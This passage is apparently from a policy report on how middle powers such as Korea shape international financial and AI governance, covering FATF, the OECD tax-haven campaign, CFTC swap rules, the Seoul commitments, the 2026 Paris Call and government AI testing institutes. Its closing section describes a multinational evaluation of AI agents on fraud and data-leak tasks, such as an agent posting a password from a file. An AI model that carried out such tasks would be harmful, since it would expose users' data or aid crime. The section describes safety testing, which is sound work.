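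The second reform concerned people banks turn away. About 1.4 billion people have no bank account, and a bank that fears penalties may demand documents a market trader doesn't have. FATF (2025) replaced the word "commensurate" with "proportionate" throughout its recommendations and now requires countries to allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is low. For example, a bank might ask for less proof of identity for an account with a small balance limit. Supervisors must also consider whether banks are doing more than the rules require.

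Mexico appears to have been the main sponsor of this second change. Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates standards and consults on guidance to better promote financial inclusion* (2025) reports that financial inclusion was a key priority of Mexico's FATF presidency. The president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, revealed the new listing rules at a conference in London a week before FATF confirmed them, according to AML Intelligence's *FATF confirms new 'greylist' rules, aimed at helping poorer countries* (2024). Before the 2025 change, FATF held a public consultation and received more than 140 responses from banks, payment companies, non-profit organisations, academics and others.

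The poorest countries' contribution is harder to determine. FATF gave their difficulties as its reason for the listing reform, but in its announcement it did not credit any government with proposing the change. FATF also had its own reason, since it wanted to focus on countries that pose a greater risk to the financial system. Complaints from outside most likely had more effect once a member that shared some of them chaired FATF.

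The new criteria are fairer in one respect, because every FATF member that performs badly enough now qualifies for priority review, however rich it is. But a non-member with a mid-sized financial sector can still be listed without having a vote. In the month of the reform, FATF added four non-members under the old criteria: Algeria, Angola, Côte d'Ivoire and Lebanon, according to the People's Bank of China's *High-Risk Jurisdictions and Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring Published by FATF* (2024).

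Tom Keatinge of RUSI, a London security institute, wanted FATF to go further and hold international financial centres to higher standards because they still help illicit money move around the world (RUSI's *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024)).

The effect of the 2025 wording depends on how supervisors interpret it. CGAP, a research group on financial inclusion, points out that simpler checks must still "effectively mitigate" the risks, and a cautious supervisor could read that strictly. FATF also cannot make a bank in New York keep an account that loses money.

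### The tax havens and the American reversal

In the late 1990s, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, started a campaign against what it called harmful tax competition. Its members were losing revenue to many small states with low taxes and strict bank secrecy. The political scientist J. C. Sharman describes the campaign in *Havens in a Storm*, and *Lessons From the Last War on Tax Havens* (Sullivan, 2007) summarises and tests his account.

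The G7 asked for action in 1996, and the OECD set its criteria for tax havens in 1998. In June 2000 the OECD published a list of 35 havens, including the Bahamas, Jersey, Panama and Vanuatu. Those that did not promise reform by 31 July 2001 could face "defensive measures", such as special taxes on payments to them or the loss of tax deductions for companies that used them. The Clinton administration supported the campaign, and its Treasury secretary, Lawrence Summers, welcomed the list (U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Welcomes OECD Report on Harmful Tax Competition Havens*).

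The havens could not match these threats, so they attacked the fairness of the campaign. Luxembourg and Switzerland belonged to the OECD, had strict bank secrecy and had refused to endorse the 1998 report, yet neither was on the list. The havens could therefore argue that the OECD was asking small outsiders to accept rules its own members rejected. They coordinated their position at a Caribbean summit in July 2000 and at a meeting of Commonwealth finance ministers in September, which was useful because 25 of the 35 were current or former British colonies. In January 2001 they took their complaints directly to the OECD, and in March they formed their own organisation.

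Meanwhile, they gained allies in Washington. Andrew Quinlan, a former Republican congressional staffer, and Daniel Mitchell of the Heritage Foundation campaigned against the OECD through a new lobby group, the Center for Freedom and Prosperity. Conservatives in Congress wrote to the Treasury because they disliked attempts to stop countries competing on tax, and the Congressional Black Caucus wrote because it feared for the fragile economies of Caribbean neighbours. Milton Friedman and 199 other economists asked President George W. Bush to end American support for the OECD initiative, according to International Tax Review's *Milton Friedman criticizes OECD initiative*.

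In February 2001 the new Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, backed the OECD's work on transparency but said other parts were under review. On 10 May he withdrew support for the wider campaign. Accountancy Age's *OECD pledges to continue with crackdown* quotes him as troubled by the "underlying premise that low tax rates are somehow suspect". The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 107-152* includes that statement and his letter of 7 June to the other G7 finance ministers, asking them to concentrate on one aim, getting information from other countries about specific taxpayers.

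The July deadline passed without sanctions. The OECD extended it to 28 February 2002, according to *OECD report on tax havens released* (2001), a notice from Inland Revenue, New Zealand's tax authority. The OECD also dropped its objection to companies with no real local activity.

The OECD also accepted what became known as the Isle of Man clause. A tax haven could leave the OECD's list by promising to exchange information, but many havens added this clause, which made their promise conditional on every other haven and every OECD member doing the same. Since Luxembourg and Switzerland, both OECD members, had not agreed, Sharman concludes that the havens "were in effect not committed to anything". Sullivan calculates that the promises should have led to 990 agreements between pairs of countries, but by 2007 there were about 15.

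Sharman argues that the lobby group was pivotal in the American reversal. Lukas Hakelberg disagrees in *The Swift Return of Tax Competition*, arguing that the Bush administration was critical from the start and gave the lobbyists only part of what they wanted. It removed the measures against tax avoidance, which would have affected American multinationals, and kept nominal support for those against evasion. Sullivan thinks O'Neill's narrower aim may even have helped a campaign that lacked focus, and that the Isle of Man clause damaged it instead.

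The order of events supports the view that Washington's decision mattered most. The havens had complained for almost a year and had won meetings, but the main concessions, including the clause, came after O'Neill's statement. His administration could cite the charge of unfairness as a respectable reason for a policy it may have preferred anyway. The havens took from the same charge the wording of the clause, which let them use the OECD's inconsistency as a legal excuse.

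Later events support the same view. The havens eventually agreed to report foreigners' accounts automatically, though they expected to lose money. In *The redistributive impact of hypocrisy in international taxation*, Hakelberg and Schaub (2018) attribute their agreement to American pressure. Hakelberg points out in *The Hypocritical Hegemon* that the United States did not impose the same reporting duties on its own banks. The charge of hypocrisy was at least as strong as in 2001, but this time the United States was making the demand, and the charge did not stop it.

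### American derivatives rules and the letter of August 2012

By contrast, regulators in Australia, Hong Kong and Singapore agreed with the purpose of the American rules and wanted the United States to accept that their own rules already served it.

The dispute concerned swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one. After the financial crisis the G20 agreed to regulate this market more tightly. The United States moved early with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which covers swaps abroad that have a "direct and significant" connection with American commerce. In July 2012 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator, proposed guidance on what counted as such a connection. Under the proposal, a bank in Sydney that dealt enough with American clients would have to register in the United States and might have to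 obey both Australian and American rules.

Five agencies from the three jurisdictions replied in a joint letter on 27 August. Gibson, Yuen, Teo and colleagues (2012), in *CFTC's Proposed Guidance on Cross-Border Application of Certain Swap Provisions*, warned that the two sets could conflict. A bank might be unable to send customers' data to the United States, for instance, without breaking privacy law at home. They made several requests:

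- The CFTC should judge foreign rules by their results, or rely more on foreign supervisors, instead of comparing them rule by rule.
- It should treat compliance with global standards, such as Basel's and IOSCO's, as evidence that a country's rules were good enough.
- It should consider waiting for international agreement before applying its requirements abroad.
- It should delay registration and allow banks to carry on as usual while it assessed their home countries.

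Japan's regulator had also objected earlier that month, according to WatersTechnology's *CFTC Under Fire from Asia-Pacific Regulators*. On the same day as the joint letter, SIFMA, the American securities industry's association, argued in its *Comment Letter on the Proposed Interpretive Guidance on the Cross-Border Application* (2012) that the CFTC was exceeding its legal authority. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2012) had complained in June that the CFTC was using informal guidance in place of a formal rule. In October, the finance ministers of Britain, France and Japan joined the European Commission in asking for substituted compliance, according to Flanagan's *Overseas Regulators Call on CFTC for Swaps Harmony* (2012).

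Substituted compliance means that a regulator lets firms follow another country's comparable rules instead of its own. The CFTC had already included it in the July proposal, so the objectors cannot take credit for the idea. The CFTC had yet to settle how it would apply substituted compliance, to which countries and how soon.

### What the CFTC granted

The CFTC approved its final guidance in July 2013, along with an order that gave foreign dealers in six jurisdictions relief until 21 December at the latest. Banks and regulators both applied for recognition. The Australian Bankers' Association had applied on 22 April, according to the CFTC's *Comparability Determination for Australia* (2013), and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority applied on 12 July, according to the CFTC's decision on Hong Kong.

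On 20 December, one day before the relief ran out, the CFTC recognised some of the rules in Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland. Nazareth (2014), in *CFTC Issues Cross-Border Substituted Compliance Determinations*, sets out the details:

| American requirement | Could dealers follow home rules instead? |
|---|---|
| Supervising staff, planning for emergencies, managing conflicts of interest | Yes, in all six |
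| Compliance officer, risk management, keeping swap records | Yes, in all six, with conditions |
| Confirming and reconciling trades | In the EU only |
| Daily trading records and trading documents | Partly, in the EU and Japan |
| Central clearing and trading on approved platforms | No |
| Sending risk and compliance reports to the CFTC | No, though the reports could cover home rules |

This removed much of the operational duplication for the five Australian banks registered as swap dealers. The CFTC said it looked at outcomes and did not require identical rules, which was close to the letter's request. But it still compared each requirement separately, kept its right to examine the banks and see their records, and did not wait for international agreement.

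Having comparable rules at home made recognition possible. In its account of Australian law, the CFTC noted that the country's bank supervisor had based its framework on the Basel Committee's principles. The CFTC could refuse recognition to a country that had not finished its own rules, even if that country complained about American overreach.

Singapore signed the letter but was not among the six, which the CFTC described as the places where foreign swap dealers were "currently organized". Singapore had a good argument and a capable regulator, but it was probably left out because it had no registered dealer of its own that needed a CFTC decision.

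The foreign regulators also had an ally on the commission, Commissioner Scott O'Malia, but he had only one vote and lost. O'Neill, by contrast, could change American tax policy with a statement. O'Malia voted against the guidance, as he explained in *Interpretive Guidance and Policy Statement Regarding Compliance With Certain Swap Regulations* (O'Malia, 2013), and dissented again in December. He supported the recognition but thought it too narrow, and complained that the full commission had seen foreign regulators' comments on the drafts only a few days before the vote.

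### IOSCO's task force

IOSCO set up a task force on cross-border regulation in June 2013. Its chairman, Ashley Alder, headed Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission, one of the five agencies behind the 2012 letter. The final report, IOSCO (2015), drew on a survey of 37 regulators and described three ways to treat a foreign firm. A regulator can apply its domestic rules in full, recognise the rules of the firm's home country, or join a "passport" scheme in which approval in one member country is valid in all.

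Many financial firms wanted IOSCO to take charge of the problem. The task force declined to write mandatory guidance because securities regulators are bound by national law, which IOSCO cannot override. It also warned that a regulator with many countries to assess tends to start with the largest markets, so firms from smaller markets have to wait.

Alder (2016), in *Cross Border Regulation*, still saw progress, and noted that American regulators had moved a long way from their earlier "hard line". The task force can't have caused the first step, because the CFTC made its decisions almost two years before the task force's report. It did contribute a shared vocabulary for later negotiations. IOSCO published another report on the subject in 2019 and one on good practices in 2020, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *IOSCO report good practices on processes for deference* (2020).

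### Using these methods on AI

Accusing another government of inconsistency is the easiest method, and almost any state can use it in AI. If Korea asked large developers for the same safety frameworks and incident reports that California already requires, the US government would find it awkward to call the request an attack on American business. It might do so anyway, and the later history of the tax havens suggests that embarrassment alone would not stop it. A state making this argument also needs an ally with authority in Washington, or at least a company that would rather comply than fight.

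Australia needed the United States to recognize its rules because Australian banks were subject to American ones. With AI, substituted compliance would mostly work in the opposite direction. Korea has no frontier developer that needs such relief, and is more likely to decide whether an American company's compliance with American rules is enough to satisfy Korean ones.

That gives Korea something to offer, because a developer that has already met California's requirements would save money if Korea accepted them. Korea could also copy the conditions set by the CFTC, which let foreign banks follow their home rules but insisted on receiving their reports and seeing their records. Korea could accept a developer's Californian safety framework on condition that Korea's regulator receives every incident report the developer files in California, at the same time and in the same detail.

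## Hosting summits and drafting the texts

South Korea hosted the G20 leaders' summit in November 2010, only twenty months after joining the Basel Committee. Committee members spend much of their time reacting to other people's drafts, while a summit host usually writes the first draft and has a large say over the agenda, the invitations and the timetable.

Korea was the first country outside the G8 to host the G20 leaders. In *Seoul-searching*, Cherry and Dobson (2012) divide the agenda into inherited business, such as IMF voting rights and the Basel III rules, and subjects that Korea chose to promote, mainly development and financial safety nets. Safety nets are credit lines and similar arrangements that a country can use when foreign investors suddenly withdraw their money, as they did from Korea in 1997. The Korean government chose not to add other large subjects, such as climate change.

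Development was only partly Korea's addition to the agenda. President Lee Myung-bak had been asking for it since at least 2009, but the Toronto summit of June 2010 had already created a working group on it, chaired by Korea and South Africa. In Seoul the leaders gave that group a multi-year action plan. Korea had to compromise to get the plan. It had grown rich partly by protecting young industries from foreign competition, a strategy other members would not have endorsed, so its officials talked about infrastructure and education instead.

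Korea also invited five countries from outside the G20: Ethiopia, Malawi, Singapore, Spain and Vietnam. The leaders then made it a rule that later summits would have at most five such guests, at least two of them African.

The procedural changes lasted longest. The development group reported to the next summit, in Cannes, and France again held the Business 20, a meeting of chief executives that Korea had started. The group and the Business 20 were both still active more than a decade later. There was less progress on financial safety nets. After the summit, an analyst at a Korean research institute was still urging the government to keep the subject under discussion, although Korea did win the chair of a G20 task force on capital flows in 2011.

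Hosting the summit gave Korea little help with the dispute between the United States and China over the value of the yuan. Finance ministers had agreed the principles three weeks earlier, and President Obama criticised China's currency again as soon as the summit ended. Korea also failed to use the summit as a deadline for its stalled trade agreement with the United States. A deputy finance minister proposed renaming Basel III "Seoul I".

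Cherry and Dobson think Korea's strongest motives were domestic politics and the national brand. If so, those motives are a weakness in negotiation, because a host that has promised its voters a success needs an agreed text more than its guests do. A guest who dislikes a clause can therefore wait for the host to soften it.

### The Hiroshima process

Japan used its G7 presidency in 2023 to start the Hiroshima AI Process. By October the G7 had agreed on eleven principles and a code of conduct under which developers should look for risks before and after release, publish what their models can and cannot do, and share information about incidents. Since 2025 the OECD has run a questionnaire in which companies can describe how they apply the code, and it publishes their answers.

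The code is voluntary. A company that skips the questionnaire risks minor embarrassment, such as a lower rating from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that counts Hiroshima reporting among its indicators.

Canada helped write the Hiroshima code of conduct as a G7 member, while Korea could only endorse it afterwards, through a "Friends Group" that Japan set up for about fifty countries. Japan's drafting has remained influential since its G7 presidency ended, because officials tend to start new texts from old ones. The Paris Call of 2026 lists the Hiroshima process first among the efforts it builds on.

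### What companies promised in Seoul

Britain and Korea co-hosted the second AI summit in May 2024. They announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day, according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Sixteen companies signed immediately, and four more joined later. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, China's Zhipu and Korea's Samsung and Naver among the first sixteen.

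The commitments are more specific than the Hiroshima code. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) sets out the main steps:

1. The company assesses the risks of a model throughout its life, including before release.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it.
3. It decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold.
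4. If no safeguard brings the risk back below the threshold, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

A company might decide, for example, that a model crosses the threshold if it can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. By the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, each signatory also had to publish a framework explaining its thresholds and procedures.

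It is remarkable that companies agreed to the fourth step, but each company chooses its own thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises the arrangement for this, and notes that companies also revise their commitments unilaterally.

### How far the signatories have kept their word

The promise to publish a safety policy is the easiest to check. When the sixteen signed, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. By March 2025, METR (2025) counted twelve companies with policies. The additions were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. So nine of the seventeen signatories that had started without a policy had produced one.

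The other eight signatories did not publish a full policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of them as 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Emirati Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two were IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. METR counted neither document as a full policy. The eight included all three Chinese signatories. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* still recommended that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, publish a full framework.

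The published frameworks are also rather weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 54%, three times the median.

Some of the evidence about companies' conduct comes from the companies themselves. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists xAI as having put most of its policy into practice, based on the company's own survey answers. By the following July, the institute's reviewers had found no procedure at xAI that linked a crossed threshold to a decision about release, and they gave the company an F.

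The promise to stop has fared worst. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached the limits they had set, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have anything durable to replace it. On the day of the signing, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned that the commitments would need other regulatory measures alongside them, Tech Monitor reported.

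Before the Seoul summit, three companies had published frontier AI safety policies. The summit's commitments called for companies to publish one by February 2025, and nine more did. Several of them, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published in the last days before the deadline, which suggests that the commitments played a part. However, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that companies had been publishing such policies since September 2023, so some of the nine would probably have followed anyway. The summit's hosts influenced what companies published and perhaps some of their internal testing, but not the conduct that matters most, since companies retreated from pausing.

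Korea's own share is harder to estimate, because Britain had asked leading companies for their safety policies before the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the official text is on a British government website. Naver's framework may be the best candidate for a Korean contribution, because Korea's government has more influence over Naver than over any American developer.

The commitments may have had a larger effect through legislation, which has begun to build on these frameworks. California's law, for example, requires the large developers it covers to publish a framework even if they no longer want to. The law was not Korea's work, but companies probably found it easier to accept a legal duty to publish frameworks they had already written.

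### A treaty with a choice in it

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding text in the group. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Those members negotiated the convention with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico. Korea did not take part.

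The convention requires governments to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It doesn't deal specifically with frontier models, and it leaves out national defence.

The hardest argument was about private companies. The United States wanted the treaty to cover only public authorities unless a state chose to go further, while the European Commission wanted it to cover business as well. Under the compromise, a state that ratifies must apply the full treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, it need only "address" the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, either by applying the treaty's obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It declares which it has chosen.

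If two states ratify the treaty, one could pass a law requiring every AI company to assess how its products affect human rights, while the other could point to voluntary guidance and existing consumer law. Both can argue that they have complied. The Basel rules often allow similar national discretion, but here it covers the companies that build nearly all frontier models.

Washington thus won a weaker text for everyone and then signed it. A signature without ratification does not bind the United States, so the other negotiators gave up much of the treaty's reach for a commitment that may never take effect. A treaty without the United States would have reached American developers even less, but it would have set a clearer standard for the states that ratified it. Any host that wants a frontier state's signature faces the same choice between a weaker text with that state and a clearer one without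 it.

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France tried a different format on 9 November 2026, in which governments and companies signed the same document. Three days earlier, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) had reported that he was inviting researchers, practitioners and industry figures to the Élysée, his official residence. About fifty people took part, many by video, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Macron held the meeting on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, when officials and journalists were already in the city.

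The result was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which contains three main commitments. The full text is in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The signatories will first build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is meant to cover misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and models that act outside human control. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Under the text, the existing network of government testing bodies will help make evaluation methods comparable.

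In the second commitment, on responsibility, signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. Governments also accept that their laws should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

Under the third, they will share information and early warnings about serious incidents and try to classify incidents in the same way. Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a permanent mechanism for cooperation would help.

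Developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will install fail-safe mechanisms that can shut a model down during training and internal use as well as after release. Covering the period before release goes further than many safety rules, which begin when a product reaches customers. A developer's most capable model may run inside the company for months before anyone outside sees it.

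Several qualifications narrow these promises. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already works with outside testers may not have to change anything. The shutdown promise covers only operations within the developer's control, and Mistral cannot switch off copies of its models that other people have downloaded. The text acknowledges the danger of users stripping safeguards from downloadable models but contains no specific measure against it.

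The Paris Call also doesn't commit developers who install a switch to using it. It has no shared risk limits, meaning no agreed level of danger at which a developer must stop. If Anthropic and OpenAI each found that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, one could halt training while the other continued with extra monitoring, and both could say they had kept their word. In this respect the Paris Call asks for less than the Seoul commitments, which at least required each company to name its own limit.

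The clause on national standards could be the most useful one for a middle power, because it doesn't specify which country's authorities count. To use it, Canada, for example, would first have to adopt a safety standard for frontier models. It could then remind Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft that they had promised strict compliance with such standards. The companies would probably reply that they meant the authorities with jurisdiction over them, but that would be awkward to argue in public.

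### Two lists and one extra word

Governments published slightly different versions of the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada published the first, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published its version the next day.

| | Canadian version, 9 November | Dutch version, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
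| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |
| Areas that need immediate results | Transparency, incident reporting, risk management | The same three, plus verification |

The Canadian version describes the declaration as open to new endorsements, which explains the growing number of governments. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, may have withdrawn, or an official may have left it off by mistake.

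The extra word, "verification", is more interesting because a company can manage and report on its risks by itself, whereas verification requires somebody else to check. The word is also in the host's own text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which went online about an hour after the Canadian one. Perhaps a government asked for it at the last minute, or perhaps Ottawa posted an older draft. "Verification" appears only in a sentence about areas of consensus, and none of the three commitments specifies who will verify what, so its main value is that whoever drafts the next text can build on it.

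### Who stayed away

Neither of the two frontier states, the United States and China, signed the text, although the US Treasury secretary took part. Google and Meta did not sign either, so of the companies with leading models only Anthropic and OpenAI clearly did. A host can get a frontier state to take part, in person or by video, but that government still decides what to sign. France had learned this at its first AI summit in February 2025, when China signed the declaration but the United States and Britain, which has signed the current text, refused.

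France found it much easier to gather signatures for its declaration on protecting children from unsafe AI, because few politicians want to explain why they refused to sign such a text. Dozens of countries signed, including the United Arab Emirates, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). The Emirates were not among the nine governments on the Dutch list.

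Korea was not on that list either, though the text cites the commitments companies made in Seoul. Bad relations with France do not seem to be the reason, since the two presidents had met in Paris in September and concluded 16 cooperation documents, some of them on AI (김, 2026, *한-프랑스, 협력문건 16건 채택…국방서 AI·원자력까지 '전방위' 공조*). Korea can still join, and it has a good reason to do so soon, because if the signatories do write a common evaluation framework, late objections may achieve as little as they did with Basel II.

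Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, says the Paris Call has no means of enforcement. CeSIA has wanted something much stronger for some time, and its *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* argues for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would set common red lines and check that countries observe them. CeSIA expects companies and states to abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles. It had also complained, in *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, that the 2025 summit brought no significant progress on coordinating against risks.

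The record of the Seoul commitments gives CeSIA good grounds for this. But its alternative, an inspection agency, would need the consent of the United States and China, and neither would sign even the voluntary text. CeSIA is right about what would reduce the risk, but France could not have obtained it on 9 November by drafting a stronger text.

### Has Paris changed anything yet?

The Paris Call does not yet pass the test of influence. Its requests can be compared with the Seoul commitments and with what each company already did, but the declaration does not itself change any law, contract or company policy. Less than a month later, there is no sign that any developer has behaved differently because of it. France may also have asked some signatories for things they already planned to do, such as Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators.

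Some of the promises would be easy to check in 2027. Anyone could see whether the public repository exists, and whether a developer has published its test results in the standard format or described how it would shut down a model that it uses only internally. An even simpler check is whether Mistral, a French company, has published the full framework it promised when it signed in Seoul. It signed again in Paris, but as of last summer it had not published the framework. If France can't get the framework from Mistral, it is unlikely to get more from OpenAI.

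The host's advantage will soon pass to other countries. Britain, which holds the G20 presidency in 2027, wants to bring international AI standards to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Korea is due to hold the presidency in 2028. The United States and China are both G20 members, so Korea would be hosting the two governments that France could not persuade. When Korea hosted the G20 in 2010, its most durable success was on development, where it had chaired a working group before the summit began. To repeat that with AI, Korea would need a similar group, preferably with a Korean chair, by the end of Britain's presidency.

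## Testing frontier models and supplying expertise

The governments and companies that signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and security in November 2026 promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Evaluation means structured testing of a model's capabilities, safeguards and behaviour, and several governments have set up public institutes to do it since 2023. A country can have a good institute without having a frontier developer, so testing is one of the few ways for such a country to examine an American model while the company can still change it.

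### How testing can become influence

A developer that wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a nerve agent can hire chemists, but it lacks access to everything a government knows about weapons programmes. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A developer that shares its model early therefore learns something it could not easily find out alone.

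Other governments may also copy a capable institute's methods. One possible example is the human uplift test, in which researchers measure how much better people do a dangerous task with a model than without it. Schwab and colleagues found this kind of test in only two of the 101 documents they collected: the British institute's 2024 description of its methods and the EU's Code of Practice. The British document came first, so the EU's drafters may have taken the idea from it, but they could also have taken it from developers or academics.

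Governments without their own testers can also use other countries' test results. A health ministry, for example, could rely on them when deciding whether hospitals may use a model. This route is the least developed, because most rules that require a test don't specify what counts as passing. It could still matter a great deal in negotiations. Australia won its exception in Basel partly because its agencies had the figures, and an institute could give a country its own figures on AI.

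### Britain's institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Leading developers have let it test models before release.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits British government testers with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. If a developer fixes one of them, a government other than the US or China has changed a frontier model before its release, which is a more direct effect than any summit declaration has had. But the count comes from the British government's own annual report, and the developers might have found some of the weaknesses themselves.

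Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, the AI Security Institute's free program for running tests. In 2026 the institute added an Engineering Playbook that explains how it evaluates models, because, it said, sharing its methods "lowers the barrier for others".

All of this rests on voluntary cooperation. The institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

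### Seventeen days without access

That cooperation broke down in September 2026, when Anthropic released a model called Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations but not to the British institute. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

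On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. The official explanation was that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the report, and Anthropic appeared to have complied.

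The administration then changed its mind. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Seventeen days is a long time for testing before release, even though it is short for a diplomatic dispute. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*), 19 days before the policy changed.

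It is also unclear whether Britain deserves credit for the reversal. British officials may have persuaded Washington, but the administration was softening its position on AI safety anyway. Two days before the Telegraph's report, the administration's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents.

Critics of relying on testing usually point out that access depends on developers' goodwill. The September episode strengthens their objection, because access depended on Washington's goodwill as well. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the administration was already dictating by July which companies could use new models. A British law requiring companies to submit their models would help against a reluctant developer, but much less against one whose own government had told it not to comply.

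A state can reduce this dependence by testing models it can obtain without permission. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and the developer cannot revoke downloaded copies. An institute can also buy ordinary access to a closed model after release. But the best closed models are usually more capable than the open ones, and ordinary access shows testers only a model's inputs and outputs. The developer can also close a tester's account, and is harder to persuade to change a model once millions of people are using it.

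### The international network

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the new name reflected the network's long-term priorities.

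The main work of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes so far has been three joint tests. In the first, a pilot, members tested a model on two platforms, Britain's Inspect and Moonshot, which Singapore later used in the third exercise. They recorded settings such as the maximum length of an answer so that they could discuss how differences in method affected the results. A model may fail a test simply because one laboratory cuts off its answer. The network drew lessons about how to run tests together rather than about the model.

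The second exercise tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented it in Paris in February 2025 in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

The third exercise was the most ambitious. It covered agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task. Britain led the part on cybersecurity and Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe how Singapore's part worked:

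1. Members assembled 158 tasks in English, half on fraud and half on leaks, mostly from public collections, and adapted them for agents.
2. They translated the tasks into eight other languages, including Korean, Japanese, French and Kiswahili, and native speakers checked the results.
3. Two models attempted the tasks with simulated tools, so that no real money or data could go astray.
4. Two other models judged each attempt, and human annotators then marked it as a pass or a fail.

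Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport, and a safe agent should refuse them. Others hid a risk in an ordinary request. In one, a user asks the agent to post some messages from a file, one of which contains a password. The agent should leave that message out or ask the user about it.

The testers also measured how often the judging models disagreed with people:

discrepancy rate = tasks on which the human and the model judge disagree ÷ tasks the human could mark

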